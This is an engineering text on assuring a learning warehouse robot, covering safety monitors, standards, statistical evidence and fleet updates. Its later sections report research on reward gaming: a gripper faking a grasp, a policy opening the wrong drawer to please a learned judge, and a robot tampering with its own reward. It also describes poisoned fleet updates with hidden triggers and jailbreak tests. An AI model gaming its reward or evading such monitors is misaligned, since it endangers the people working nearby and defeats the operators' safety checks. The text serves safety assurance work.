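
D = v·t + v²/(2a) + u·(t + v/a)

The first two terms add up to the distance the robot travels before it stops, and the last is the distance the person walks in that time. With v = 1.5 metres per second, t = 0.3 seconds, a = 1.5 metres per second squared and u = 1.6 metres per second, D is about 3.3 metres. The maker might add a margin and require the detector to report anyone within 3.5 metres, in any posture, soon enough for the robot to react within 0.3 seconds.

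The maker also needs a limit on false alarms. A needless stop on a motorway can cause a rear-end collision, and in a warehouse it may tempt staff to switch the detector off. The 1 per cent error rate from the car example would be too high for the warehouse. At ten images a second, an eight-hour shift produces 288,000 images, so that rate would mean 2,880 false detections. The car can tolerate it because its decision software combines many frames before it acts.

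The 95 per cent figure is also risky if testers pool the frames from all the signs, because a detector that misses every frame of one sign in twenty could still pass. Missing one frame in twenty of every sign would give the same score but is probably harmless. For the picking robot, counting encounters with people is better than counting images.

### Bounding the conditions and justifying the data

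Next, the maker lists the conditions in which the requirement must hold. Paterson and colleagues list four amounts of rain, four of fog, four glare settings, three light levels, three degrees of obstruction and three of damage to the sign. Even this short list gives 1,728 combinations, although some cannot occur in practice. A list for the picking robot might include posture, clothing, lighting, dust on the lens and how much of the person a shelf hides.

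The maker can shorten the list by restricting where the robot works, but only if something enforces the restriction. For example, the maker can assume there will be no visitors in the aisles if the warehouse door is kept locked, but not if the warehouse holds open days.

AMLAS then requires a justification of the data under four headings. The car examples in this table come from Paterson and colleagues.

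| Property of the data | Car example | Picking robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance: it resembles what the machine will meet | Images from Germany include signs that UK roads do not use, so the developers remove them | Images taken at head height do not suit a camera mounted at knee height |
| Completeness: it covers the listed conditions | Too few images show heavy rain, so the developers add synthetic ones | Some images must show people kneeling in a dim aisle |
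| Accuracy: the labels are right | The outline must enclose the whole sign, even if a branch hides part of it | The outline must include legs hidden behind a carton |
| Balance: each class has enough examples | The developers merge rare wildlife signs into one class and leave out surplus speed-limit signs | Kneeling people need many more images than their share of encounters would suggest |

An assessor should look closely at how the developers filled gaps in the data. Synthetic rain reflects what the developers believe rain looks like, which may differ from real rain. Merging rare classes can fill a gap, but it can also hide one. For example, if the developers grouped kneeling, crouching and lying people as "not standing", the group could look large enough even though it contained hardly anyone lying down.

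The developers keep separate data for training and for their own tests. A third set, the verification data, is for checking the finished model, and AMLAS requires people independent of the development to collect and manage it. Otherwise the test can be far too easy. For example, if frames from one video end up in both the training and verification data, the detector is partly tested on people it was trained on.

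### Testing inside and beyond the conditions

Training involves chance, so two runs with the same data produce different networks. Paterson and colleagues therefore have developers train many candidates, discard those that fail the requirements, and choose the one with the best trade-off between misses and false alarms. The evidence applies only to the chosen network, not to the training process that produced it.

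Verification data should over-represent hard cases. For cars, Paterson and colleagues suggest combinations such as fog, low light and a partly hidden sign. For the picking robot, testers might include a person in dark clothing kneeling behind a trolley while the sun shines through the loading door. Testers should report results separately for each condition, because an average over a set of hard cases does not predict performance in ordinary use.

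Testing beyond the listed conditions checks whether the detector responds safely to inputs unlike its training data. *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*, from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC, 2022), includes the objective "Operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated". If the detector doesn't recognise a person in a carnival costume, it must still avoid treating the aisle as empty, for example by reporting an unknown object so that the robot stops. SCSC acknowledges that its objectives have more support in theory than in practice.

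Mathematical proof can supplement tests. Paterson and colleagues describe a technique that models fog as a disturbance of adjustable strength and proves that fog below a certain strength does not change how the network classifies any image in the verification set. The proof covers only those images and that model of fog. Such methods also cannot yet handle many of the large networks that industry uses.

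For high integrity levels, tests alone are hopelessly slow. Suppose that people step into the robot's path ten times an hour and the stop needs performance level d, which allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. If every missed encounter counts as a dangerous failure, the detector may miss one person in 10 million. A run of n independent encounters without a miss shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true rate is below p if

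(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or roughly n ≥ 3/p

If p is one in 10 million, n is 30 million. At one staged encounter a minute, day and night, the test would take 57 years. Simulation is faster, but the maker would have to show that the detector fails on simulated people in the same ways as on real ones.

### Arguing the result

The last stage of AMLAS checks the model on the hardware the customer will receive. Developers often compress a network to run on a small onboard computer, which can change its outputs, so they must repeat the verification tests on that computer. They also record their assumptions about factors such as the camera model and lighting, and arrange for someone to notice when one stops being true.

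The safety case connects these results to the original hazard. For version 3, the top claim might be that the detector meets its safety requirements in aisles 1 to 12. Four claims support it: that the requirements follow from the hazard, that the data represents those aisles, that independent tests confirm the performance, and that the delivered robot behaves like the tested one. Each claim needs evidence, and each assumption appears beside the claim that depends on it, so an assessor who learns that the warehouse has changed its lamps can find the affected claims.

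A well-organized safety argument can still rest on weak evidence. Paterson and colleagues list as open questions how to define precise metrics for safety requirements, how to justify data from a safety perspective, and how to monitor whether the evidence remains valid. Research teams, including one led by Hawkins, have applied AMLAS to pedestrian emergency braking, a wildfire alert system and software that recommends sepsis treatment. These cases show that teams can follow the method, but not that the resulting systems have fewer accidents. AMLAS focuses on supervised learning for perception and prediction, so it fits the person detector in version 3 better than the motion policy.

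### Which AI technology, and where in the safety function

How much of this work a component needs depends on what it does. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), *Functional safety and AI systems*, classifies AI in two ways. The first is how well engineers can assure the technology:

- Class I: existing functional safety standards are enough.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but engineers can name the properties that the technology needs and methods to achieve them.
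- Class III: engineers cannot yet name a sufficient set of properties and methods.

The second is the usage level, which describes the AI's relationship to the safety function.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example in the picking robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and able to make its decisions automatically | A camera detector that triggers the stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but unable to make its decisions automatically | Diagnostic software that looks for dirt on the scanner |
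| B1 and B2 | Used only to develop the safety system, with or without automatic decisions in the result | A tool that helps to write the stop's code |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | The motion policy, which influences how often the stop has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and sufficiently separated from it | Software that forecasts tomorrow's orders |

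Engineers use the technology class and the usage level together to decide what measures are needed. They can apply existing standards to Class I technology at any usage level. Class II technology needs extra measures suited to its usage level. The report gives no recognised way to assure Class III technology at levels A1 to C. At level D, even Class III technology needs no special AI measures, as long as the separation holds.

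A deep network for detecting people is in Class II at best, and in Class III if its maker cannot name adequate methods. If it triggers the stop, its usage level is A1. The same kind of network used only to aim the gripper is at usage level C. The robot's autonomy level does not affect the class or the usage level.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives guidance but no requirements that a maker could certify against. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply requirements, with separate parts for guidance and examples. TS 22440 was still in preparation in 2025, so a contract that cites it should specify the part and date.

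For road vehicles, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. It covers requirements, data, verification, the safety argument and monitoring for AI in vehicles. It supplements ISO 26262, which deals with hazards caused by malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which deals with hazards that arise without a malfunction. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is provisional and ISO has to review it within three years, so this one may change by the end of 2027.

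### A certified stop around an uncertified planner

Under the usage levels, the maker can keep the learned software out of the safety function and put a safety monitor between it and the motors. This is easier than proving that a learned detector misses fewer than one person in 10 million.

In version 3, the monitor could work like this:

1. The learned policy looks at the camera images and proposes a speed and direction.
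2. The monitor reads the distance to the nearest object from the laser scanner.
3. It calculates D for the proposed speed, using the formula above.
4. If the object is farther away than D, the command goes to the motors.
5. If not, the monitor lowers the speed until D is short enough, or stops the robot.

The robot needs about 3.3 metres of clear space at 1.5 metres per second, but only about 1.25 metres at 0.5 metres per second. The monitor can therefore let it move slowly past a parked trolley that would otherwise block its way.

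The monitor responds to any solid object in the scanner's view, so it doesn't have to recognise people, and a kneeling picker is no harder to detect than a standing one. Its program is short enough for engineers to review completely, and they can estimate the failure rates of the scanner and relays from experience. The maker certifies the stop to level d, as it would for version 1. Even if the policy then outputs a badly wrong movement, the robot won't drive into anyone the scanner can see, provided that the policy cannot alter or bypass the monitor.

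*Safe-ROS* is a working example of this design. Benjumea and colleagues equipped a small four-wheeled inspection robot with an ordinary, formally unverified navigation program and a separate stop function that follows explicit rules. One rule is to stop at once when an obstacle is within 5 centimetres. They used model checking, which explores every possible run of a program, to prove that the function follows this rule. They also verified its connection to the navigation program and tested the whole robot in simulation and in a laboratory.

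A proof of this kind can establish safety only if the rule itself is adequate. With the braking rate assumed for the picking robot and a delay of 0.1 seconds, a robot can stop within 5 centimetres only if it is moving slower than about 0.27 metres per second. Above that speed, it could obey the rule and still hit the obstacle.

The uncertified policy still affects safety. If the stop fails on a fixed share of approaches, a policy that steers towards people ten times as often will cause ten times as many dangerous failures. The monitor covers only one hazard, so it does not protect against a carton slipping out of the gripper. A scanner near the floor also cannot detect someone leaning over a shelf into the path of the arm.

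### When the monitor does not help

A monitor that can only stop the robot is sufficient only if the robot is safe when stopped. A humanoid that needs power to balance is not, and neither is a car that brakes to a halt in a fast lane. Stopping the picking robot can also be unsafe at certain moments. If it has pulled a heavy carton halfway off the top shelf, stopping leaves the carton hanging over the aisle. If the arm has pinned someone against the shelving, stopping keeps them there.

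The maker can give the monitor better options, such as lowering the load or backing away slowly. But each option requires its own check. The monitor must confirm that nobody is behind the robot before it backs away, and that nobody is under a carton before the robot lowers it. With enough of these options, the monitor becomes a second planner that is almost as hard to assure as the first. It is often better to reduce the number of bad moments, for example with a shelf design that lets the robot support a carton before pulling it out.

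The other main weakness is that the policy and the monitor can share perception. Suppose each misses one person in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss one person in a million. If a tenth of each one's misses have a common cause, such as a person kneeling in shadow, both miss about one in 10,000. If both use the same detector, they miss the same one in 1,000, and the monitor adds no protection against that error.

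Safe-ROS has part of this problem because its navigation program and its stop function read the same laser scan, and its verification does not cover the processing that turns raw sensor data into that scan. A fault in that processing could give both an incorrect scan. The stop function still protects against bad planning, which is what Benjumea and colleagues designed it for.

Google DeepMind, which develops AI models for robots, also relies on several layers of protection. *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the company's semantic, physical and operational layers and compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier. The layers cover for one another only if their holes are in different places, so an assessor should ask, for every pair of layers, whether a single cause, such as a dirty lens or an unusual posture, could defeat both.

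### Whether robot models respect physical limits

Some makers now build learned policies on general AI models, so it matters whether such a model will stay within a limit given to it in words. The best-known tests are Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks. According to *ARC*, the 2025 version, ASIMOV-2.0, has three parts, which test whether a model can identify how an injury could happen, stay within the limits of a particular robot body, such as its maximum force or reach, and detect danger developing in a video.

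Every major model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, broke the constraints in at least 30 per cent of cases when the task combined the robot's limits, physics and images. Models did better on dangers presented in text than in video, and the small models that fit on a robot did worse than large ones running in a data centre.

These models are more than a year old, and *ARC* comes from a company that proposes its own certification scheme for robots and so has a reason to stress the failures. The benchmark tests a model's answers, whereas a robot has a motor controller that can block excessive force, so the figure does not mean that a robot would exceed its limits in 30 per cent of its movements.

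Newer results are much better, but they measure something different, resistance to deliberate misuse. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of several hundred dangerous instructions disguised as normal requests. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5 per cent of them, up from 82 per cent for the earlier Gemini Robotics ER 2, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report. A model could refuse every malicious instruction and still misjudge whether a 9-kilogram carton is too heavy for a gripper rated at 8 kilograms. An attacker can also keep trying until something works, so a low average failure rate is less reassuring than it would be for random errors.

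For version 3, the maker should not rely on the model to enforce a limit that hardware can enforce. A weight sensor and a simple rule can stop the gripper from lifting 9 kilograms, whatever the model outputs. The model's output matters more for hazards that are hard to measure, such as a leaking carton of cleaning fluid.

### Why task success is not a safety figure

Makers more often publish a robot's success rate at its task. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 took metal brackets from bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed. Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands while another model kept track of the work,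 and together they succeeded 96 per cent of the time.

This is an impressive result for a learned policy on a working production line. Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said performance fell only slightly when the robot moved to the real line, after a few weeks of extra training. But as 凤凰网科技 notes, the company did not disclose the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the pace of the line. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from 80 to 99.9 per cent, whereas with 960 successes in 1,000 attempts the range would be about 95 to 97 per cent.

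The rate also depends heavily on the task. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), another Chinese report, says the new model succeeded 93 per cent of the time at closing a toolbox, 75 per cent at taking a cup off a hook and 52 per cent at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that a robot using the previous model picked objects up from a shelf 76.3 per cent of the time but from the floor only 45.7 per cent. A warehouse owner who keeps most stock on low shelves would therefore need success rates measured on low shelves.

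Even a precise success rate would not show how safe the robot is, because it does not measure harm. At 96 per cent, version 3 would fail 24 times in a shift of 600 picks, but most of these failures might leave a carton on the shelf and hurt nobody. The robot could also hit a picker's shoulder while moving a carton to the right bin, and the pick would still count as a success. Nobody can work out the rate of harm from the success rate without knowing what happened in each attempt.

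The units also differ, because a success rate is a share of attempts and a performance level limits dangerous failures per hour. To judge safety, an assessor would want to know how many hours people spent near the robot, how close it came to them and at what speed, how often the protective stop acted, and whether it ever failed to act. A trial in an area without people could produce a high success rate without providing evidence on any of these points.

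Broader reviews of robot models also find that safety evidence lags behind task performance. Kube and colleagues compared 324 models with 149 criteria for industrial use, including safety, response time and the cost of integration. Even the best models met only a fraction of them. A language model made most of the 48,276 judgements under deliberately conservative rules, which the researchers checked against expert opinion. The survey may therefore underrate models whose developers published few details, and it is more reliable as a record of what developers document than as a measure of what their robots can do.

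Better task performance can make a robot more dangerous. Gemini Robotics 2.5 completes tasks 20 to 30 per cent faster than its predecessor. If version 3 made a similar gain by moving its arm 30 per cent faster, the arm would have 69 per cent more kinetic energy. The protective stop might then need a higher performance level, as with version 4's gradual speed-up, even if the success rate stayed the same or improved.

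## Assuring a robot that goes on learning in service

If version 4 of the picking robot adjusts its policy every night, by February it will no longer be running the policy that an assessor tested in January. The certificate will still describe the arm, the scanner and the stop, but not the software that sets how fast the arm moves and how close it passes to people.

In *Trust & Safety* (2021), a chapter of an Australian robotics roadmap, Devitt, Horne and colleagues expected that assurance before sale would become unworkable because software is easy to update, and that slow certification would become impractical because updates are frequent. They suggested automating assurance with software that constantly checks whether a robot still follows its rules.

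Updates can now come very fast. In *Learning while Deploying* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues had 16 two-armed robots learn while they restocked groceries, made tea and packed shoes. A central computer pooled their experience and sent them all a new policy every 50 training steps. After four hours, the average success score across eight tasks was 95 per cent. Makers have good reason to want such gains, but no assessor could examine each policy before it reached a robot. Approval of version 4 therefore has to cover both what the robot does on delivery and how it may change afterwards.

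### Four types of adaptation

Diemert and Weber divide a self-adapting machine into a part that does the work and a part that watches it and changes its settings. They classify each kind of change by whether it affects safety-critical functions and by what the designers have shown before delivery about its possible results.

Their example is a water heater. Cold water flows in at a varying temperature and rate, and a PID controller heats it to the temperature an operator has set. A second program retunes the controller so that the water reaches a new, higher setting within 60 seconds. The hazard is scalding, which they define as water leaving the heater at more than 90 °C for more than 2 seconds.

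Type 0, or non-interference, covers changes that do not affect safety-critical functions. In the heater, a separate monitor measures the outgoing water's temperature and, if the water is too hot, closes a valve and cuts the power within 2 seconds. Bad retuning could make the heater slow, but it could not scald anyone while the monitor works. The safety case, which stays the same for the life of the heater, has to show that retuning cannot affect the monitor and that the monitor is reliable.

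Type I, or static assurance, covers changes that affect safety, but only where the designers have defined every possible result in advance and shown it to be safe in all operating conditions. The heater might have ten controller settings that have each passed analysis and simulation. It could also have infinitely many, such as every value within a proven range. The safety case has to show that the heater uses only these settings, that each is safe everywhere the heater may operate, and that switching between them is safe.

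In Type II, or constrained assurance, the designers again define the settings in advance, but each is safe only under certain conditions. The heater starts with a cautious setting that suits almost any water supply. In a northern town, it measures the incoming water for a long time and finds it consistently fast-flowing and colder than 2 °C. It then switches to an aggressive setting and records in its safety case that it is now safe only with cold, fast water. Part of the safety case changes while the heater runs. That part has to show that the conditions hold, and either that the heater can handle a change in them or that such a change is unlikely enough to accept.

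Type III, or dynamic assurance, covers changes that nobody has listed in advance. The heater's controller is now a neural network, and the heater generates new versions of it. It tests each candidate in a set of simulated situations, adopts it only if it passes, and adds the results to the safety case. It also tracks safety performance indicators, which are measurements that give early warning of danger. One is the time the water spends above 85.5 °C, which is within 5 per cent of the limit. If this exceeds, for example, 60 seconds in an hour, the heater resets its controller. Nobody can know at delivery whether every future network will be safe, so the safety case has to justify the test procedure despite its known limitations.

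Whether a system learns does not determine its type. Software that learns which of ten proven settings to use on a water heater is still Type I, because a poor choice makes the heater slow but not dangerous. Diemert and Weber illustrate the types only with the water heater, and they call this one example clearly insufficient as validation. They add that for a real heater they would probably just recommend the monitor.

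### Version 4 in each type

The same robot can belong to any of the four types, depending on what its maker lets it alter.

| Type | What version 4 may change | What the safety case has to show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Its routes and the order of its picks, while a separate monitor limits its speed and stops it | Nothing that the robot learns can alter, delay or bypass the monitor |
| I | Which of ten speed profiles the arm uses | Every profile is safe in every aisle and on every shift, and so is switching between them |
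| II | The same, plus a fast profile for aisles closed to pickers | A locked gate keeps people out, and the arm slows down before anyone can reach it if the gate opens |
| III | The network that decides how fast and how close the arm passes people | The robot's own tests are good enough, it never runs a network that fails them, and the indicators reveal errors that the tests miss |

A real robot would probably make several kinds of change at once, and Diemert and Weber want designers to classify each separately. They count a function as safety-critical if its misbehaviour could contribute to a hazard, which is broader than the EU's legal definition of a safety function. A learned grasp that could drop a carton on someone's foot is safety-critical by their definition, so version 4's certified stop is not enough to make all of its learning Type 0. Learned grasping is Type 0 only if something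 else protects people from falling cartons, such as a barrier that keeps feet out of the way.

Type III gives the robot the most room to improve, but its safety case depends heavily on experience gathered in service. Frequent changes make that experience much less informative.

### How weekly updates weaken the evidence

Suppose version 4 is Type III and its protective stop must meet performance level d, which allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. The rule used to calculate the number of test encounters for version 3's person detector also works for hours. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). If none occur, the 95 per cent upper bound on λ is about 3/T.

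To show a rate below one per million hours, the maker therefore needs 3 million hours without a failure. A single failure in that time would raise the bound to about 4.7/T.

As Zhao, Salako and colleagues explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), the 95 per cent means that a robot worse than the target would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of completing the test without a failure. It does not mean that the robot has a 95 per cent chance of meeting its target.

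A fleet of 1,000 robots that each work 3,000 hours a year accumulates 3 million hours in a year, but those hours can be added together only if all the robots run the same software throughout. The table assumes a year with no dangerous failures.

| Software in the fleet | Hours per version | Upper bound per million hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One version all year | 3,000,000 | 1 |
| A new version every quarter | 750,000 | 4 |
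| A new version every week | 57,700 | 52 |
| A separate policy on each robot, changed every night | 8 | 365,000 |

With weekly updates, the bound is 52 times weaker, and a year without failures supports only performance level a, the lowest. If every robot learns separately each night, the record of any one policy cannot rule out a failure rate of one every three hours. The robots may be very safe, but their records alone are not enough to show it.

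The maker also has to know which software each robot was running. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a fleet of up to 96 robots that share what they learn and may run different versions of the policy at the same time. Unless the logs record the version, the fleet's total hours are weak evidence that any one version is safe.

### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

In the table, every update counts as a new robot. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) supports this strict view, holding that tests can support a reliability claim only for the version tested, and that reusing data from earlier versions of learned components is probably infeasible because nobody can explain how the models work. But it seems wasteful to discard 3 million hours of evidence because the robot now grips soft bags differently.

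Zhao and colleagues propose a middle way, conservative Bayesian inference. A Bayesian assessor starts with a probability distribution for the failure rate and updates it with test results. But few people can justify a complete distribution, and when a test produces no failures, the answer depends heavily on the distribution they chose. In the conservative method, the assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports. The calculation then uses whichever distribution consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable result.

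For an update, the assessor needs to state:

- θ, the confidence before testing that the old version met an engineering goal stricter than the required rate
- φ, the confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one
- a lower limit on the failure rate, because hardware can always break

Zhao and colleagues apply this to self-driving cars that have to match the fatality rate of human drivers. The 3/T rule would require 275 million miles without a death. If the assessor is already 90 per cent confident that the cars' fatality rate is a hundred times lower than that of human drivers, the old version needs only 69 million. The further mileage needed for the new version depends on φ. The last column below applies the same formula to the picking robot, with a required rate of one failure per million hours, an engineering goal a hundred times stricter and about 750,000 failure-free hours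 on the old version.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Extra miles for the car | Extra hours for the picking robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 per cent | 0 | 0 |
| 99 per cent | 19 million | 210,000 |
| 80 per cent | 170 million | 1.9 million |

With just 1 per cent doubt, the fleet needs more than three and a half weeks of failure-free work, so weekly updates would still be too frequent. At 80 per cent confidence, the new version needs far more evidence than the old one did, because the maker had strong confidence that the old version met its engineering goal but believes only that the new one is probably no worse. If the maker's confidence in the goal comes from a conventional safety monitor that the update does not change, the maker may be able to claim the same confidence for the new version. It would then need about 750,000 hours, or 13 weeks.

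A longer record for the old version helps only up to a point. If φ is below 100 per cent, an extremely long perfect record eventually increases the new evidence needed. This happens because such a record fits best with an almost perfect old version, and the assessor has already allowed for some chance that the new one is worse.

Doubts also accumulate over a series of updates. If each weekly update has an independent 99 per cent chance of making the robot no worse, the chance that none of the year's 52 updates made it worse is 0.99⁵², or about 59 per cent. An assessor should therefore check which version the maker compares each update with, because a robot can be no worse than the previous week's version almost every week and still slowly deteriorate.

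The method does not supply φ. To justify a φ of 99 per cent, the maker has to show that the change is bounded, for example that the update can alter only the choice of grip, that speeds stay within the old range and that the new policy passes all the old tests. Showing this is easier for a Type I change than for a new neural network.

Similar calculations apply when the robot stays the same and its surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that moves from winter to summer driving in one city, where the share of hazardous scenarios falls from 14 to 9 per cent. In the example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. A maker could use this approach for a robot that moves to a quieter warehouse. It would not help with a move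 to a busier one, because the assessor would have no reason to think the new conditions were at least as safe. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

### Gaming the objective

To judge whether an update could make version 4 worse, an assessor needs to know how learning robots go wrong. An autonomy level gives no information about this.

A common problem is that a robot can raise its score without doing what its designers wanted. Version 4 might earn a point whenever something breaks a light beam above the bin. It could then earn the point by waving an empty gripper through the beam instead of delivering a carton. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a similar case, in which a robot triggers a sensor without completing its task, and advises developers to record real performance separately from the training score. Dharna, Lu and colleagues collected 26 accounts of surprising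 AI behaviour in *AI Finds A Way* (2026). In a case from 2017, a simulated gripper moved between the camera and an object so that it only seemed to grasp the object.

A robot may be gaming its score even when its success rate is rising. In *CriticHack* (2026), Luo, Xu and colleagues trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The score came from Robometer, an AI model that uses camera images to rate how well a robot has followed an instruction. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. When the score came instead from the simulator's own data on whether the right drawer was open, training raised success by a similar amount and left wrong-drawer failures roughly unchanged.

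They then ran the policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each kind of training. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3 per cent before training to 24.2 per cent after training with Robometer, compared with 10.0 per cent after training with the simulator's own signal.

Robometer had looked accurate. It scored a random success above a random failure 85 per cent of the time, mainly because most failures were attempts that achieved little. Against attempts that opened the wrong drawer, it scored successes higher only 54 per cent of the time. For training that keeps the new policy close to the old one, the best policy follows a simple rule:

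new share of an outcome ∝ old share × e^(score ÷ β)

where a smaller β means a stronger push towards high scores. An outcome therefore becomes more common if it scores better than the attempts it can replace. Opening the wrong drawer scored far better than achieving nothing, so training increased it along with success.

This lets developers score the untrained policy's attempts before training and check whether any kind of failure scores above the attempts it would replace. The prediction held in all nine studies in which Luo and colleagues tried it. They fix the problem by scoring each attempt again on images in which the objects not named in the instruction are back in their original places, so that moving the wrong object earns nothing. With this change, wrong-drawer failures on the real arm were 10.8 per cent. The images are easy to produce in a simulator but would be harder to produce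 for a real warehouse.

In version 4, the equivalent failure would be taking the neighbouring carton. This would usually only cause a wrong delivery, but it could be dangerous if that carton is too heavy for the gripper or contains acid.

A robot can also start gaming its reward long after delivery. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes a simulated robot that could tamper with its own reward in one small region. Random movements were very unlikely to reveal this, so the robot typically discovered it only when its target happened to lie inside the region. The robot then learned to exploit it. Similarly, version 4 may have behaved well for six months only because no carton has yet led its gripper to the light beam.

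### Exploration, lost skills and people's habits

A robot that learns by trial and error has to try actions whose results it cannot predict. If version 4 tries something new on one pick in a hundred, a fleet of 1,000 robots that each make 600 picks a shift will try 6,000 such actions per shift, in aisles where people work. Any of these actions could be unsafe, even if the robot never repeats it.

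The robot could practise in simulation instead, but the simulator may be wrong about the events that matter. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) tested simulators that had learned from 10,000 rows of data recorded from a four-legged walking robot, none of which contained a fall. The simulators predicted ordinary walking accurately, but when they were used to train new policies, they predicted a fall in at most 0.2 per cent of 512 episodes. The same policies fell in all 80 test episodes when physics, instead of the learned simulator, determined what happened. Training had led the policies into situations far from the recorded data, where the simulators overestimated how well they would do. A simulator that learned only from version 4's safe days could have the same fault.

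Learning something new can also damage an old skill, because a neural network uses many of the same parameters for different tasks. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues froze the part of the policy that processes images and language and updated the part that generates movements while their robots were learning on the job. They also kept mixing older data with the new.

The system in *Learning from Fleet Experience* trains on a rolling window of recent successes, which saves storage but can let rare cases drop out. Suppose version 4 handles glass bottles only in December. By the next December, its policy may have changed hundreds of times with no bottles in the training data. If it had become worse at handling them, its average success rate would not reveal this, because bottles are a small share of the work. The maker needs to keep a set of old tests and repeat them after every change.

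People also adapt to the robot. Pickers who work beside version 4 learn that it always swings its arm to the left, so they pass on the right. If an update reverses the swing, the new movement is no more dangerous in itself, but for a few days people will step into the arm's path. Such an update could change the risk graph's rating for avoidance from P1 to P2. *Acceptable Misalignment* lists over-reliance on robots and the ways robots alter their surroundings among the effects that designers cannot fully foresee. The paper is conceptual and measures neither effect. It concludes that the remaining risk must be limited and justified, and that its assessment must stay open to revision.

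### One update for a whole fleet

Robots that pool their experience learn much faster than a single robot. *Learning from Fleet Experience* reports that pooling experience from 96 robots raised the success rate for packing a phone and its accessories into a box from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent, measured on two robots that had not supplied training data. After an initial phase with human teachers, people only had to mark each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene. The researchers call this improved reliability, but they measured task success, not safety.

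The same connection can spread a mistake to every robot at once. In the published procedure of Wang and colleagues, the central computer sends the latest policy to the whole fleet at fixed intervals without testing it first. Skipping the test is reasonable in a supervised experiment with 16 robots, where people could step in, but it would be reckless in a thousand warehouses.

An attacker could also exploit a robot's learning in service. Kolhar warns that one compromised robot in a fleet that shares policy updates could submit manipulated data or plant a hidden trigger that later causes misbehaviour. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on shared learning. Kolhar therefore wants makers to test the point where updates are combined as well as the resulting policy. Possible defences include combining updates in a way that tolerates a few malicious ones, automatically checking for unusual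 updates, and requiring cryptographic proof of each update's origin.

Staged release limits the damage from honest mistakes and attacks alike. Suppose that a bad update makes the protective stop fail once in 1,000 hours. If all 1,000 robots receive it, the maker can expect about 58 dangerous failures in the first week. If only ten robots receive it, they work 577 hours that week and should have 0.58 failures on average. But the chance that they have any failure at all, and so reveal the problem, is only

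1 − e^(−0.58) = 44 per cent

The trial would therefore probably miss a failure rate a thousand times the permitted maximum. A trial with 100 robots would almost certainly reveal the problem, but the robots would have about six dangerous failures during it. Staged release puts fewer people at risk, but a short trial without failures is weak evidence that an update is safe.

### What each remedy guarantees

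Makers have several ways to control a learning robot, and they protect against different things.

| Remedy | What it guarantees if it works | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gated updates | Every released version has passed a fixed set of tests | Dangers that the tests do not include |
| Constrained learning | A stated quantity, such as arm speed, stays within its limit whatever the robot learns | Hazards that the limit does not cover |
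| Pre-approved change plan | An assessor has accepted the permitted changes and their tests in advance | Changes outside the plan, which need a new approval |
| Rollback | The robot can return to software with a known record | Harm before the return, and surroundings that have changed since |
| Monitoring | Someone finds out when a measured indicator gets worse | Dangers that nobody measures, and harm before the alarm |

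Constrained learning gives the firmest guarantee because it does not depend on predicting what the robot will learn. But the limit on the robot's behaviour has to be enforced outside the learned policy, for example by a separate safety monitor. A penalty in the objective is much weaker because other rewards can outweigh it. If a robot loses ten points for moving too fast but gains twelve for the time it saves, it will learn to move too fast.

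The gate for an update should use a different judge from the model that scored the policy in training, because the policy may have learned to get high scores from that model without doing the task well. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for judging robot policies, finds that researchers have hardly studied how far a policy can be optimised against a learned judge before the scores stop reflecting the task. Makers should therefore include physical tests with known right answers, such as whether the robot stops for a dummy in the aisle.

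Type I suits a pre-approved change plan. The maker lists the speed profiles that version 4 may choose, the evidence for each and the events that suspend the permission. The assessor assesses the plan once, and the robot can then change every night within it. Type II also fits if the plan includes the conditions and how the robot checks them. A plan for Type III can only specify the procedure, so the assessor is approving the quality of future tests without knowing their results. EU law would still forbid learned changes that could create a hazard.

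The old version's good record may not hold after a rollback, because pickers may have adapted to the newer behaviour and the stock may have changed. Switching software on a working robot also creates hazards. *Learning from Fleet Experience* points out that a command calculated before a robot's control program restarts can arrive afterwards and move the robot according to a situation that no longer exists. The control system it describes therefore labels each command, and the restarted program discards any calculated before the restart. A rollback needs the same precaution, and the robot should be stationary and its gripper empty when it happens.

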